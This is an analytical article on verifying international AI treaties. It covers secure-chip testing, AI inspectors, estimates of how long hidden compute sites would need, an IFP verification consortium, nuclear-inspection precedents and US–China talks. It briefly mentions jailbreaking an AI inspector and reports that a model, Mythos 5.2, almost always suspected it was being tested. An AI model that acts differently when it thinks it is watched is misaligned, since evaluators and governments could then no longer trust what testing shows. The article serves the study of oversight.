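Two countries could test a model inside a secure part of a chip that runs only code they have both approved. Neither the developer's weights nor the testers' questions would have to be revealed. The testers could then confirm that the weights they tested matched the ones in use. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist attack by a determined state.

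IFP describes another option, an AI inspector that reads a company's secrets, reports only whether the company broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped. The company could try to trick the inspector with a jailbreak. Neither method solves the problem UK AISI had with Mythos 5.2, which in nearly every run considered that it might be in a test. Two governments could be certain they had tested the right model and still not know how it would behave after the test.

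### How long would a hidden site need?

The following is a rough calculation made for this purpose, not a figure from any of the studies. Suppose a treaty bans unapproved training runs above 10²⁶ computing operations, and a country has declared 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40% of that during training, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. Breaking the limit would then take 2.9 million chip-days:

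10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million

The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would need, assuming each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. The last column uses 10²⁵, the highest starting threshold for regulation among the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed.

| Hidden chips | Compared with declared chips | Electricity | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
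| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.5 megawatts | 8 years | 9½ months |
| 5,000 | 5% | 7.5 megawatts | 19 months | 8 weeks |
| 20,000 | 20% | 30 megawatts | 5 months | 2 weeks |

A site with 1,000 chips hardly matters at the higher limit. One with 20,000 would matter a great deal, but it would use as much electricity as a large factory, so intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of noticing it. A site with 5,000 chips is harder to deal with because it is fairly easy to hide and could finish within two years. Newer chips are faster, so a cheater would need fewer of them.

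Inspectors' mistakes at known sites could matter more than hidden sites. The 100,000 declared chips provide 36.5 million chip-days a year. If inspectors could account for 95% of that time, the remaining 1.8 million chip-days would be too few for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. But at the same accuracy, a country with a million chips would have 18 million unexplained chip-days, enough for six such runs. Inspections would therefore have to be more precise in countries with more chips, which are also the countries that most need inspecting.

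Better training methods also help a cheater. IFP thinks the efficiency of training may be improving at least tenfold a year, faster than the older estimate of tenfold every two years. At IFP's rate, the owner of the 5,000 chips could wait a year and then train an equally good model in eight weeks. The project would take 14 months instead of 19. The run also wouldn't break the treaty, because it would use only 10²⁵ operations.

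Governments could settle much of the argument about hidden sites by comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with a count of installed chips. If the records showed 105,000 chips in this example and inspectors found 100,000, they would know how large a hidden site to look for. Manufacturers in every producing country, including China, would have to disclose these records.

### IFP's plan to build the tools

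IFP proposes that the US center and industry jointly lead an AI Verification Consortium. The consortium would decide what future agreements might need to check, set deadlines for the technology and give grants to technical teams. It would also set up shared hardware test sites, because one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions. The center couldn't pay for this from its current budget, so the plan depends on chips from companies and money from philanthropists.

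The consortium would also run contests, open to anyone, with small prizes for solving well-defined problems. One such problem is detecting training that a site's operator tries to disguise. Another is speeding up cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, which are still far too slow for frontier models. IFP cites ZPrize as a precedent, a set of industry-funded contests that paid out more than $4 million for faster cryptography of this kind and achieved average speed-ups of 2.3 to 11.3 times.

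In a larger contest, AI companies or national institutes would each get a small cluster using less than a megawatt. They would make mock agreements, for example to run finished models but not train new ones. They could win prizes by cheating without getting caught or by proving that someone else had cheated.

This is probably the most useful part of the plan, because nobody knows how often inspectors would catch a cheater. IFP acknowledges that no contest can match what a state's intelligence services might do. It also says some rules may be impossible to verify even in principle, such as one allowing a certain kind of training only if its purpose is to make a model safer.

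Finally, the consortium would coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre to show that the separate tools work together at a reasonable cost. American intelligence agencies would try to defeat its defences. Sceptics and optimists could agree beforehand on a test of success, such as well-funded attackers failing for a year to hide a large training run there.

IFP admits that American involvement might make other governments trust the technology less, but thinks speed matters more. That approach may end up taking longer, because Chinese engineers would want to take any such device apart before allowing it into a Chinese data center. If they found something they couldn't accept, the designers might have to start again. Publishing the designs from the beginning would reduce this risk.

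### Lessons from nuclear and chemical inspectors

The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) give some idea of what an inspection agency costs and can achieve. The figures for staff and money are approximate.

| | IAEA | OPCW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 2,500 | 500 |
| Regular budget | Over €400 million a year, more than a third of it for nuclear inspection | €80 million a year |
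| A success | In 1992, found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't add up | By 2023, had verified the destruction of all 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons |
| A failure | Missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War | Syria used sarin in 2017, after it had supposedly given up its stockpile |

Both failures involved things that governments hadn't declared. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the secret work went on. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity, but only in countries that accept them. Members of the chemical weapons treaty can demand a short-notice inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

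Catching a violation doesn't by itself stop it. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had more than a decade of warning but failed to prevent the test.

AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium leave particles that inspectors can pick up on a cloth long afterwards, but a training run leaves no such residue. An AI chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work within hours. Nuclear inspectors also have a stable threshold to work from, roughly eight kilograms of plutonium for a bomb, whereas the computing power needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.

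The comparison with nuclear and chemical weapons is more encouraging on supply. Belfield argues that the concentrated chip industry makes AI easier to control than nuclear equipment. The largest AI projects also need huge amounts of electricity, unlike a small chemical weapons laboratory.

Negotiators can also choose a rule that they can check. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need. Instead, they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, and continued to allow underground tests. For AI, a comparable first agreement might cover only the largest data centers.

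### How much the two countries control

IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and that American models are about eight months ahead. The blueprint for joint development by mid-sized economies put US computing power at about 14 times that of the other six G7 countries combined. Together, these ratios imply that the United States has 85% of the computing power held by the G7 countries and China, while China has 9% and the other six have 6%. The estimates come from different dates and leave out countries such as South Korea and the Gulf states, so these shares are approximate.

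The American advantage in making chips is much larger, at 50 to 100 times, when allies' production is included. IFP says China has narrowed the gap by buying permitted chips, smuggling others, using foreign factories and renting computing power abroad. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to chips, including those in overseas data centers, AsiaOne reported.

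An agreement without China might work for a while. Scher and Thiergart write that if export controls and very strong security kept everyone else from reaching the frontier, the United States could manage the risk with domestic law, at least in the short term. But if American companies paused for more than about eight months, Chinese developers could catch up. IFP also says well-resourced states can already steal model weights. Tighter controls on chips and copying might at best extend the American lead to more than two years.

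An agreement that included China but not the United States would leave out most of the computing power and the most capable models. It might still limit which open-weight models Chinese companies release.

### What a coalition of other countries could do

A coalition that included neither the United States nor China, such as the signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call, would have some influence through its markets. It could require developers to prove that the model they were selling was the same one its testers had examined. This wouldn't cover models that companies use only internally, including those they are using to automate AI research. If a developer accepted the condition, that would be good evidence of the coalition's influence. If it withdrew or delayed its models instead, the members would learn how much inconvenience their voters would tolerate.

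Some possible members also control parts of the chip supply. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory. Their governments could in theory hold back even American developers, but they depend on the United States for customers, components and, in South Korea's case, military protection. They are therefore more likely to agree to a registry of chip buyers than to a boycott.

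Countries that host data centers have a more practical form of influence. IFP notes that American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing power in third countries. Thailand, for example, could require cloud companies to report who rents thousands of advanced chips and to let inspectors check those reports. Developers could avoid this by moving the work home, but Chinese companies might struggle to, since they rent abroad partly because they lack chips at home.

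Other countries could also build the inspection tools before the great powers agree to use them. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, an international group of scientists began working out how to detect underground nuclear tests with earthquake sensors. The treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996, but it has still not come into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Its monitoring network works nonetheless, and detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. But the United States and China both take part in that network. A coalition without them could design similar tools for AI but couldn't install them in either country.

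### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States.

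The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the governments agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would be in November. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

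On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. He wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

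Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent's account of the meeting included the promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, which none of the methods above could easily verify. There seems to be no public account of a separate November session on AI, or of anyone using the incident channel. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

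IFP wants the countries to use the dialogue to write compatible guidelines for managing the risks of AI research done by AI. They would also discuss which verification tools each might accept and whether to inspect each other or use a third party. As a precedent, IFP cites the voluntary safety commitments that American and Chinese companies both signed in Seoul in 2024. IFP also wants the Network of national institutes to work with Chinese testers.

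These are modest requests, and neither country would have to limit its AI development to meet them. But the same IFP report also recommends that the United States increase its computing advantage to well over 100 times and spy more on Chinese AI companies. IFP expects a larger lead to give American negotiators more leverage, but Chinese officials could just as well conclude that chip tracking is another way to enforce export controls and refuse to discuss it.

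The Miami meeting will give some evidence about who is right. If the two governments name technical experts, set a date for them to meet and put verification on the agenda despite the new chip restrictions, IFP's approach will look more realistic. A joint test of the incident channel would be stronger evidence, because each side would have to show that somebody answers when the other calls.
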